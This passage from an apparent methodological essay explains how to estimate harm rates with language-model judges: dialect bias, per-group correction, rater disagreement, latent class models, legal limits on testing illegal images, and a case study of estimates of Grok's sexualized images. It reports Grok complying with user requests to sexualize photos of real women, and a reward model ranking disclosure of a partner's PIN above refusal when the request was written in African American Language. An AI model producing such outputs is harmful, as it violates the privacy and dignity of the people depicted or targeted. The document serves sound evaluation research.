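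Flag rates alone can't separate these causes. In the earlier example, apparent rates of 1.9 and 4.9 percent could come from equal true rates and unequal specificity, or from true rates of 1 and 4.3 percent and a specificity of 0.99 for both groups. To tell the two apart, people have to label a sample of images from each group. The detector in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* dates from 2018, so its results may not apply to the language models that evaluators now use to judge images.

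### Dialect and target in judgments of text

Research on dialect began with older toxicity detectors. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which showed that both the detectors and the labels used to train them were more likely to mark tweets in African American Language as offensive. Biased labels can mislead any audit, because if the human labelers and the judge both mark the same harmless tweets as offensive, the judge will appear accurate.

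Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which are used to train chatbots and, much like language-model judges, rate how helpful or safe an answer is. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers from mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

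Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the same question was in African American Language. A judge with this fault would miss harm in African American Language that it catches in mainstream English, which is the opposite of the excessive flagging found in 2019.

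The evidence from human-written text is less clear. All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English than to the rule-based translations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the African American Language version higher. Awkward translations may explain part of the first result. In an earlier study, readers rated the naturalness of text from one of the translation tools at only 3 out of 5. The second test is also limited, because the models scored the texts without a prompt, which isn't how developers normally use them.

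Newer studies also find dialect bias, though they measure different things:

- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real African American English text and found that all six models tested favored continuations in standard English. It argues that artificial translations make the bias look smaller than it is.
- *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated African American and Nigerian vernacular with more negative housing-related adjectives than standard American English with the same meaning. Standard Nigerian English sometimes had the opposite effect, so the prestige of a variety seems to matter separately from the speaker's nationality.
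- The format of the task may matter as well. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) links stronger bias to showing a model two texts together, whereas a judge in a harm evaluation usually labels one output at a time.

These results are a good reason to test a hate-speech judge for dialect bias. They can't be used to correct a harm rate, because preferring standard English or associating a dialect with negative adjectives isn't the same as flagging a lawful post.

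An evaluator can measure the difference in false positive rates with pairs of lawful posts that have the same meaning in two dialects. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the judge flags only the vernacular version in 40 and only the mainstream version in 10. The false positive rate is then 3 percentage points higher for the vernacular, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Speakers of the vernacular should check that the two versions have the same meaning, since otherwise the correct label might differ.

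The same method can test whether a judge's labels depend on which group is targeted. The evaluator replaces the name of one group with another and compares the labels. But the law may require different labels for the two versions, so a lawyer has to label both. Von Cossel did not count the call to wipe out ethnic Germans as incitement, because they are the majority. On that contested reading, it would be legally wrong for a judge to give the same label after the evaluator swapped in a threatened minority.

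### When another model assigns the groups

Evaluators often don't know who belongs to which group, so they have a model guess. *Large image datasets* compared its scores with a model's estimates of gender and age, and *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) used Gemini to infer the gender of people in Grok's images. The model's guesses add a second source of error, which can also vary between groups. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tested three gender classifiers on generated faces and found that their accuracy depended on race as well as gender.

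In the running example, suppose that 20 percent of outputs belong to group B, and a model assigns 90 percent of each group correctly. It puts 26 percent of all outputs in group B, and nearly a third of those really belong to A. The apparent rates become

outputs assigned to A: 2.0 percent

outputs assigned to B: 3.9 percent

The measured gap is now 2 percentage points instead of 3, so random mistakes in assigning groups make the judge look fairer than it is. This calculation assumes that those mistakes are independent of the judge's. If a single model tends to label people in revealing clothes as women and flag them as sexual content, the measured gap could grow instead.

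Mixing real and inferred groups can also make a correction inaccurate. If the evaluator knows the error rates for the real groups and applies them to the inferred ones, the estimated rates are 1.1 percent for A and slightly below zero for B. Averaging these estimates, weighted by the inferred group shares, gives an overall rate of 0.8 percent, but the true rate is 1 percent.

It is better to run the same group classifier on the audit sample and measure the judge's errors within each inferred group. With enough labels, this gives the correct overall rate of 1 percent, even though many of the group assignments are wrong. But the inferred groups do have to match the real ones if the evaluator wants to say that the system harms one group more than another.

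A change in the mix of groups can still bias the method's estimate. If group B's real share rises to 60 percent, a much larger proportion of the outputs assigned to each group will actually belong to B. Applying the old error rates for the inferred groups then gives an overall estimate of 1.6 percent, which is too high but closer than the 2.3 percent from a correction that ignores groups.

### Correcting each group separately

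If the evaluator knows the real groups, the remedy is simple. People label an audit sample from each group, the evaluator corrects each group's apparent rate with that group's own error rates, and the overall rate is the average weighted by the groups' shares of the test set:

c = Σ w_g × (a_g + Sp_g − 1) / (Se_g + Sp_g − 1)

In the example, this gives 1 percent for both groups and 1 percent overall, whatever the mix.

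The number of labels needed to correct each group separately depends on what the evaluator wants to report. If that is only the overall rate, separate correction needn't require more labels than pooled correction. With 1,000 audited non-cases and group B at 20 percent of the outputs, uncertainty in the pooled specificity contributes a margin of about ±0.87 percentage points. Separate correction with the same number of labels gives about ±0.83 points if roughly a third of them go to group B. B gets more than its 20 percent share because the judge's errors vary more there.

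Reporting a rate for each group takes many more labels. With 500 audited non-cases in each group, the margin of error from specificity is about ±1.0 points for A and ±2.0 points for B. Group B would need about 2,100 audited non-cases to match A's precision. The group for which the judge errs most often needs the most labels, but it may also have the fewest outputs to label.

The number of groups also multiplies quickly. Two sexes and six regions of birth make twelve groups, even before dividing them by age. NIST has more than a million immigration photographs, but its estimate that Innovatrics 001 classifies 22 percent of 17-year-old West African girls as 25 or older still has a margin of error of ±4 percentage points.

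When a group has few labels, an evaluator has to choose between a false positive rate pooled across groups, which is more precise but may be wrong for that group, and a separate rate, which is very uncertain. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of 50 non-cases from group B, the group's estimated false positive rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 13 percent. Using the pooled rate of 1.6 percent for group B instead gives a misleading harm estimate of 3.7 percent.

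Partial pooling is a compromise. It takes a weighted average of the group's own error rate and the pooled one, and gives the group's own rate more weight as its labels accumulate:

weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose false positive rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 50 labels, group B's own rate gets a weight of about 0.23 and the combined false positive rate is 2.1 percent, which gives a corrected harm rate of 3.1 percent. With 500 labels, the weight is 0.75 and the combined rate is 3.4 percent, which gives a corrected harm rate of 1.7 percent. Both corrected rates are above group B's true rate of 1 percent. Partial pooling makes estimates less erratic across many groups, but it can't replace labels for an unusual group. With only two or three groups, the evaluator has little basis for estimating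 the variance between them.

When a harm is rare, true cases are hard to find, so it makes sense to use the labels to estimate specificity and to share one sensitivity estimate across groups. But if the shared estimate is 90 percent and the judge catches only 70 percent of cases in group B, a true rate of 1 percent in that group will be estimated as about 0.8 percent. That difference may fall within the margin of error for the overall rate, even though the estimate misses nearly a quarter of the harm to group B.

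An evaluator who can't correct each group's rate separately can still keep the groups' weights constant across tests. In the example, weighting the apparent rates 80 to 20 keeps the overall figure at 2.5 percent, even when group B makes up 60 percent of the outputs. That figure is still wrong, but a change in it reflects a change within at least one group, in either the system's behavior or the judge's errors.

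## How can a judge be checked when there is no ground truth?

To correct a harm rate, an evaluator needs an audit sample that people have labelled correctly. For legal categories, it is sometimes impossible to get one. A tester may commit a crime by making or keeping certain images. Competent raters may read the same post and disagree about whether it qualifies. Or the output may not contain the deciding fact, such as whether a woman agreed to the publication of her picture, and only other evidence or a court can settle it. These problems need different remedies, because permission to handle illegal images doesn't resolve a dispute among lawyers about what counts as an insult, and consulting more lawyers doesn't establish whether somebody consented.

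### Images that testers may not make or keep

British law makes it an offense to create, possess or distribute AI-made sexual images of children, so a tester who gets a model to produce them may commit the offense the test is meant to count. In November 2025, the Home Office concluded in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that the law either prevented companies from testing for such images or exposed them to serious legal risk. It concluded the same about extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

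Parliament then passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April. The Act lets ministers set up a defense for authorized testers, which works as follows:

1. Ministers draft regulations that define the defense, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve them.
2. A minister authorizes particular testers and can attach conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates.
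3. The minister can later change, suspend or withdraw an authorization. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

The Act alone therefore doesn't protect a tester. *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, reported in July 2026 that only some of the Act's provisions were in force and that others depended on further regulations. In late August, the official online text still marked the Act's new offense of making or possessing an AI model adapted to create such images as not in force. Anyone who wants to rely on the testing defense has to confirm that the regulations exist and that their authorization covers the planned test.

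Even an authorized tester might not be allowed to validate a judge. The Home Office defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. Running an image generator and labeling the results fits that definition. Keeping a permanent collection of labeled images to audit each new classifier fits it less clearly, because a classifier doesn't create images.

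Section 2252A of the US federal criminal code prohibits knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing child pornography as section 2256 defines it. As of 2025, it had no exemption for AI safety testing. A person charged with possession has a defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. That could help a tester who produces an illegal image by accident, but not one who collects hundreds to measure a judge's sensitivity. Online service providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but this duty does not give them a general right to produce it for tests.

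### Testing each element on lawful material

An evaluator who can't use illegal images can test the elements of the offense separately. For sexual images of minors, one classifier can detect sexual content while another estimates age, and the judge flags an image only if it is classified as both sexual and showing a minor. The evaluator tests the sexual-content classifier on lawful images of adults and the age estimator on ordinary photographs of children and adults.

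If the two classifiers' errors are independent for each kind of image, their flag rates multiply. Suppose the sexual-content classifier catches 95 percent of sexual images and wrongly flags 2 percent of others. For age, the example uses Amazon's min-range rule, with its sensitivity of 64.1 percent and false positive rate of 5.1 percent. Without independence, the probability that both classifiers flag an image can still only lie within certain limits. If they flag that kind of image with probabilities p and q, then

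max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability that both flag it ≤ min(p, q)

| Kind of image | Flagged if errors are independent | Possible range without independence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual, shows a minor | 60.9% | 59.1–64.1% |
| Sexual, shows only adults | 4.8% | 0.1–5.1% |
| Not sexual, shows a minor | 1.3% | 0–2% |
| Not sexual, shows only adults | 0.1% | 0–2% |

The judge's sensitivity hardly depends on the independence assumption here. A more serious risk is that the age estimator performs differently on sexual images, where faces may be hidden or heavily made up. If the estimator caught only 40 percent of the minors in such images, the judge's sensitivity could not exceed 40 percent, far below the range in the table.

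The evaluator can measure the most important false positive rate directly by running the complete judge on lawful sexual images of adults with documented ages. US law requires producers of sexually explicit material to keep records of performers' ages. Only the sensitivity then has to be estimated from separate tests. A police unit or charity that lawfully holds real cases might be able to measure sensitivity directly too, by running the judge on its own premises and releasing only the counts.

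This method suits offenses whose elements a judge can detect one at a time. Incitement to hatred is harder because the attack must be directed at the protected group. A judge might correctly detect a violent threat and the name of a minority in the same post but miss that the threat is aimed at someone else.

### When competent raters disagree

Raters usually have to choose one label, and the evaluator treats the majority's choice as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls requiring a single label "forced choice" and compares it with "response sets", in which raters select every label they consider reasonable. A rater could then select "harmful", "harmless" or both.

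When raters must choose one label, their answers don't show how many would have accepted both labels. Suppose 40 of 100 raters label an output harmful and 60 label it harmless. If none of the 60 considers "harmful" reasonable, then 40 percent of all raters accept that label. If 30 percent of the 60 also consider "harmful" reasonable, the total is 40 + 0.3 × 60, or 58 percent. The forced-choice data are identical in both cases, but an evaluator who counts an output as harmful when at least half of the raters accept that label would count this one as harmful only in the second case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters have no separate option for "both", infinitely many patterns of response sets (the labels each rater considers reasonable) can produce the same forced choices.

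As a result, the judge that agrees best with the majority label may give the worst estimate of the harm rate. Consider 100 outputs, of which 20 are clearly harmful, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 are ambiguous. Every rater considers both labels reasonable for the ambiguous outputs, but most choose "harmless" when they have to pick one. Judge A labels the clear outputs correctly and never flags an ambiguous one. Judge B flags all the ambiguous outputs and misses two of the clearly harmful ones.

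| | Agreement with majority label | Reported harm rate | Agreement with the "at least half accept" rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Judge B | 78% | 38% | 98% |

If an output counts as harmful when at least half of the raters accept "harmful", the true rate is 40 percent, but the usual validation would select judge A, which reports 20 percent. Judge A would be exactly right under a stricter rule that counts only outputs for which no rater accepts "harmless". The evaluator therefore has to choose the rule before choosing the judge.

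For some offenses, the law helps with that choice. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court doesn't let a criminal court convict someone for the punishable meaning of an ambiguous statement unless that court has convincingly ruled out the other meanings. If lawyers find a lawful reading of a post reasonable, someone measuring punishable insults has good reason not to count the post. A platform deciding what to send for human review might sensibly count it.

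Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity from the task where possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Otherwise, they suggest collecting response sets and comparing the judge with the raters by mean squared error:

MSE = average over outputs of Σ (share of judge's answers that include the option − share of raters who include it)²

The sum covers all the options, and the evaluator runs the judge several times on each output to estimate how often it accepts each option. If 70 percent of raters accept "harmful" and 90 percent accept "harmless", while the judge accepts them 10 and 100 percent of the time, the squared error for that output is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can ask raters for both a forced choice and every option they accept on a small subset, then use those answers to estimate the acceptance rates for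 the remaining outputs. If that is impossible, the paper recommends a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how badly the judge's distribution of answers predicts the raters' choices.

The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They ran each model ten times per item, with forced-choice and response-set prompts. They then used each agreement measure to select a judge, and assessed how well that judge would filter content and estimate how common a property was.

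The models handled ambiguity very differently. On one fluency task, the estimated probability that a model would also accept the positive label after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. On the same task, selecting the judge by one forced-choice measure led to GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. Selecting by mean squared error on response sets produced better judges overall than selecting by any forced-choice measure. It worked almost as well when the researchers estimated the response sets from only 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings.

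The conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covered nine models and found that the usual validation method could select a judge up to 31 percent worse than the one the alternative selected. The figure was 34 percent in an earlier experiment on toxicity with five models. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice labels from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets, using a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. They also assumed that all raters resolve ambiguity in the same way. None of the tasks applied a statute, so these percentages are weak evidence of the size of the problem for a particular offense.

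The same objection applies to prediction-powered inference and other corrections, because if forced choice has distorted the human rate, the corrected rate has the same distortion.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Latent class models estimate judges' error rates without any human labels. They treat the true label as an unobserved (latent) class and look for the true rate and error rates that best explain how often the judges agree. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doctors who assess the same patients. For several judges that label the same outputs, it works like this:

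1. Use the majority vote as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity as if that truth were correct.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each output is a true case, giving more weight to the judges that appear more accurate.
4. Re-estimate the rates from these probabilities, and repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

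The method relies on conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one judge's mistake must not make another judge's mistake more likely. The probability that three judges all flag an output is then

t × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

Each of the eight possible patterns of flags has a similar equation. Only seven of these equations are independent, because the shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100 percent. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate, plus two error rates for each of the three judges. In general, K judges provide 2ᴷ − 1 independent equations for 2K + 1 unknowns.

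| Judges | Sets of outputs | Equations | Unknowns |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The last row describes a design that Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published in 1980. Two judges are enough if they label two sets of outputs with different true rates. An evaluator might use answers to plain requests and answers to jailbreak prompts. But each judge's error rates must be the same on both sets, which may not hold if jailbreak answers are harder to label.

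Even with enough equations, there are two solutions, because the data would look the same if cases and non-cases were swapped and each judge's errors were reversed to match. Evaluators usually choose between them by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sexual images show minors. Each of three judges catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, and their errors are independent. Each judge flags 5.9 percent of the images, and any two judges both flag about 3.2 percent. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag only about 0.35 percent. They overlap more because both respond to the true cases. With enough data, the model recovers the true rate of 5 percent.

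### Judges that share the same mistakes

Conditional independence is often unrealistic for language models, which learn from similar data. If they make the same mistakes, their agreement will inflate a latent class model's estimates of their accuracy. In an extreme case, three judges flag the same 100 of 1,000 outputs, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, and miss the same 10 true cases. The model's estimates would be a true rate of 10 percent and no errors by any judge, although the actual true rate is 5 percent.

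Partly shared mistakes also cause serious errors. In the example with 50 images of minors, suppose that 40 of the adults look so young that all three judges flag them. Everything else stays the same. Solving the equations gives the following results:

| | Actual value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Sensitivity of each judge | 80% | 91% |
| False positive rate of each judge | 6.1% | 2.1% |

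The model has seven equations and seven unknowns, so it fits the data perfectly even if its estimates are wrong. Adding a fourth judge that makes the same mistakes would hardly help. The estimates in the table predict that all four judges will flag about 59.8 of the 1,000 images, and the actual expected number is 60.5, a difference too small for an evaluator to notice.

Models that allow for dependence between judges need more information. Four judges form six pairs, and each pair can have one correlation on true cases and another on non-cases. That adds 12 unknowns to the original nine, making 21, while the data still provide only 15 equations. The evaluator has to assume values for some of the unknowns or add human labels.

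The latent class may also differ from the legal category. The model fits whatever distinction best explains the judges' agreement, which might be "looks young" when the legal question is whether a real person is under 18. Adding human labelers as judges doesn't solve this if they also mistake young-looking adults for minors.

Kohli's nine judges made correlated errors, so together they provided only about as much information as two independent voters. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of correlated errors and shows how badly judges can miss faulty outputs. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. People labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong correction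 or referred to code that wasn't there.

Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected about 16 percent of the valid feedback. If invalid feedback were the harm being measured, most of these judges would have a sensitivity below 25 percent.

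Majority voting caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback, but it would have caught even less if the judges had erred independently. If 14 judges each had an independent 25 percent chance of rejecting an invalid item, seven or more would reject it only about 4 percent of the time. The judges therefore seem to have caught many of the same obvious mistakes and missed many of the same subtle ones. This comparison is rough because the judges' error rates varied and some votes were missing.

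Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges rejected it. This caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. The resulting estimates of the share of valid feedback from each of the six labeled models were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting on the same cleaned data. The researchers needed human labels to find that four votes worked best.

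They also tried a regression that uses 196 acceptance rates, one for each combination of model and judge, to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback from each of 14 models and two error rates for each of 14 judges. These rates alone can't determine the unknowns, even though there are more rates than unknowns. Each judge's acceptance rate is a linear function of the true share of valid feedback, so if all 14 true shares shift or stretch together, suitable changes in the judges' error rates can produce exactly the same 196 rates.

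Human labels for some of the models resolve this. With labels for five models, the largest error in Jain and colleagues' regression was 1.2 percentage points, though they tested only one kind of task and the result may not carry over to legal harms. The regression uses only each judge's overall acceptance rates, so mistakes that judges share don't bias it as they would a latent class model. But it assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, and that assumption failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

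### Experts, decided cases and invented examples

A panel of legal experts can apply a definition that ordinary raters misunderstand, and disagreements among the experts are informative. Each expert should label a post independently before any discussion, marking each element as met, not met, or impossible to determine from the output. Without the third option, the majority's guess about an unknown fact becomes the reference label. The evaluator can report one rate for posts that every expert considers punishable and another for posts that at least one does. However, experts are expensive, and those who trained together may share the same misreading of a statute.

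Decided cases come closest to a legal ground truth because a court has considered evidence on the disputed elements. A judge model that misclassifies a series of clear precedents probably has the wrong definition. But error rates on decided cases don't apply to ordinary outputs, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and many harmless posts never reach a court. An acquittal may mean only that the prosecution could not prove an element. The court may also have relied on witnesses or documents that are missing from the judge model's input, so the model should receive the facts the court established along with the post.

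A language model's training data may include a famous case, and the model may simply reproduce its verdict. An evaluator can reduce this problem by changing a decisive fact, such as whether the speaker knew that a claim was false, and asking a lawyer for the new label. If the lawyer's label changes but the model's does not, the model may be reproducing the original verdict or ignoring the changed fact.

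Evaluators can also create test items whose correct labels they decide in advance. For example, they can write two versions of a message exchange about an intimate photograph, identical except that the person pictured agrees to publication in one and refuses in the other. A judge that reads the messages should label the two versions differently, but a judge that sees only the photograph can't tell them apart.

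Such pairs are good for testing whether a judge responds to an element at all. They are weaker evidence of how often it errs in practice, because writers tend to make the decisive fact clearer than it is in real conversations. They also can't replace illegal images in a test of an image classifier, since a realistic synthetic image of child sexual abuse may itself be illegal.

### Reporting a range

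When nobody can determine some of the labels, an evaluator can calculate the result as if all of the unknown outputs were true cases, and again as if none were. These two results are upper and lower bounds that hold whatever the unknown labels are.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 random images from a system and wants to know how many show an identifiable adult naked or in sexual conduct without that person's consent. Careful labelers determine whether each image meets the visible elements of this definition. For some images, messages or statements from the person depicted establish whether that person consented.

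| What the evidence establishes | Images | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| A visible element is missing | 920 | 8 |
| Visible elements present, person consented | 25 | 10 |
| Visible elements present, person did not consent | 15 | 12 |
| Visible elements present, consent unknown | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 |

lower bound = 15 / 1,000 = 1.5 percent

upper bound = (15 + 40) / 1,000 = 5.5 percent

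The judge's apparent rate of 6 percent overstates the true rate in this sample, whatever the facts about the 40 unknown images. To allow for sampling error, the evaluator can subtract the usual margin from the lower bound and add it to the upper bound, which gives a range of about 0.7 to 6.9 percent.

The same reasoning gives bounds on the judge's error rates. Its sensitivity is lowest if the 10 unknown images it left unflagged are true cases and the 30 it flagged are not:

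lowest sensitivity = 12 / (15 + 10) = 48 percent

highest sensitivity = (12 + 30) / (15 + 30) ≈ 93 percent

The false positive rate is between 18/955 (1.9 percent) and 48/975 (4.9 percent). An evaluator could use these limits in the bounded-error methods described earlier, but should not combine the highest sensitivity with the highest false positive rate, because the 30 flagged images would have to be true cases for the first and non-cases for the second.

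Labeling more images would reduce the sampling error, but the bounds would stay four percentage points apart as long as consent remained unknown for 4 percent of the images. Finding evidence about 20 of the 40 unknown cases would halve that gap. An evaluator could also assume that people refused consent equally often in the known and unknown cases. Applying the rate from the known cases (15 of 40) to all 80 images gives a single estimate of 3 percent. But people who refused may be more likely to come forward, so the evaluator should publish the assumption and the full range with the estimate.

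Counting every unknown image as harmless would produce the lower bound of 1.5 percent, which readers could easily mistake for an estimate. The Munich team similarly labeled undecided posts as not punishable.

These bounds cover only the elements the evaluator examined. The US offense has further elements, such as publication and harm. For that offense, 5.5 percent is still an upper bound in this sample, but the lower bound falls to zero unless the evaluator also has evidence on those further elements.

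## Why did estimates of Grok's sexualized images range from 3 to 65 percent?

Evaluators faced most of these problems at once in early 2026, when they tried to count sexualized images from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. On December 29, 2025, X launched a feature that let users ask Grok to alter other people's photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. X restricted image generation to paying users around January 9. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

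Four groups estimated how much of this output was sexualized. Bouchaud published the first figure, 53 percent, for AI Forensics on January 5. On January 22, The New York Times published an estimate of at least 41 percent, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published one of 65 percent. That November, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reported about 3 percent, based on conversations that took place after the restrictions.

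Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition CCDH used, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) names the judge.

| | Bouchaud, AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues, New York Times | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Dec 25–Jan 1 | Jan 1–7, extended to Dec 31–Jan 8 | Dec 29–Jan 8 | Feb 19–Mar 27 |
| Sampling | 20,000 images, no content filter | 525,000 images | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | Recent conversations, collected at random times; 50,041 analyzed |
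| Unit | Image | Image | Image | Conversation in which Grok made an image |
| Definition | Person in minimal attire | Sexual image containing a woman | Photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; or sexual fluids | User explicitly requests an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complies |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Two models | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.5-122B |
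| Human check | 100 images | A selection of posts | Every flagged image of a child | Every flag, by one person |
| Result | 53% | At least 41% | 65% | 2.94–3.05% |

Accounts of CCDH's human check differ. Red Hot Cyber mentions human review only for the images of children, but South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson calling the whole sample "manually reviewed". The 65 percent is a human count if people confirmed all 20,000 labels, and an apparent rate otherwise.

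### Definition and unit

CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear as sexualized, so a beach photograph qualified even if the user had asked Grok only to change the sky. The group didn't examine prompts or original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexualized before Grok edited it or whether the person shown had consented, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It also couldn't distinguish edits of real photographs from images of people Grok had invented.

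Fontana and colleagues' judge had much more information, because it read the user's request and compared the picture before and after the edit. It counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied, so it excludes an image of an invented woman in a bikini, which CCDH's study counts.

The three January estimates are closer than they look, because The New York Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire were women, so sexualized images of women made up 43 percent of all images. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's estimated three million sexualized images showed women, or at most about 43 percent of the 4.6 million total. Counting only women, all three estimates are therefore roughly 41 to 43 percent of Grok's output, though some of that agreement may be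 luck because the dates, judges and definitions differ. The remaining sexualized images, mostly of men, account for about 10 percent of the total in Bouchaud's sample and 22 percent in CCDH's.

Counting images instead of conversations can also change the rate a great deal. If 97 conversations produce one ordinary image each and three produce ten sexualized images each, sexualized images appear in 3 percent of conversations but make up 24 percent of images (30 of 127). The actual effect was probably smaller, because most of the two million conversations in Fontana and colleagues' data probably contain a single reply from Grok. They divide each conversation into earlier context, a request and Grok's reply, and the conversations average 2.9 posts each.

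### Period

The best evidence that Grok's output really changed comes from AI Forensics, which repeated its own measurement. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10 percent by January 13–14. Fontana and colleagues began sampling five weeks later.

AI Forensics interprets the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards, but the users had also changed. Verified accounts made 22 percent of the images before X restricted the feature to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterward. If subscribers asked for different kinds of images than non-subscribers did, the rate would have changed even with identical safeguards.

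Image-making also seems to have become a smaller part of what Grok did on X. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok around New Year were requests for images. In Fontana and colleagues' data, Grok generated an image in only 2.5 percent of conversations. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts requests and the second counts results. The percentage of images that are sexualized doesn't show whether the total number of images fell. As a share of all the conversations collected, the confirmed cases were only about one in 1,300.

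### What the data cannot apportion

We can't tell how much of the 62-point gap between CCDH's figure and Fontana and colleagues' is due to the definition and how much is due to the date, because that would require a number from at least one of the empty cells below.

| | Late December to early January | February–March |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition (attire, pose) | 53–65% | No estimate |
| Narrow definition (explicit request, real person) | No estimate | About 3% |

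If the narrow definition would have given 40 percent in early January, then the definition accounts for 25 percentage points of the gap and the later date for 37. If it would have given 6 percent, the definition accounts for 59 points and the date for 3. Both are compatible with what the four studies published. AI Forensics' second measurement doesn't show how much of the gap each explains, because a fall in images of people in bikinis need not match the fall in explicit requests to undress someone. Fontana and colleagues say that without earlier data, they can't tell whether the abuse had become more or less common.

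Only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases involved replacing clothes with swimwear, although "put her in a bikini" was the best-known request of early January. Either the stricter definition excluded many such edits or X's new restriction had already blocked them before the count. Anyone who still has a sample of the January images could find out which by having people label a few hundred of them under both definitions.

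### How much weight can the January figures bear?

CCDH's sample is large enough that sampling error hardly matters. It counted 12,995 of 20,000 images as sexualized, and the usual margin of error is ±0.7 percentage points, or about 31,000 images on an estimated total of three million sexualized images. Errors by GPT-4.1-mini, which was used to classify whether images were photorealistic, whether they were sexualized and how old the people looked, could matter more. Red Hot Cyber reports an F1 of 95 percent for the model. Assuming that figure applies to the sexualized label and to a similar mix of images, the true rate would be about 59 percent if all the errors were false positives and about 72 percent if they were all misses, or 2.7 to 3.3 million images. This uncertainty is about ten times the sampling margin, but it doesn't change the basic finding.

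Bouchaud's human check covered 100 images and, according to a footnote, confirmed the fractions. With 100 images, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, and the check compared only totals, not individual labels.

AI Forensics' second measurement turns out to be a better check on the first. The false positive rate is a floor under the apparent rate, so a reading below 10 percent in mid-January means that the false positive rate was below 10 percent too. If it was no higher in December, and the judge was the same, then even with perfect sensitivity the true share in the first sample was at least

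(0.53 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 48 percent

Lower sensitivity would only raise the estimate. Sampling error aside, then, nearly half of the images in that sample showed people in minimal attire.

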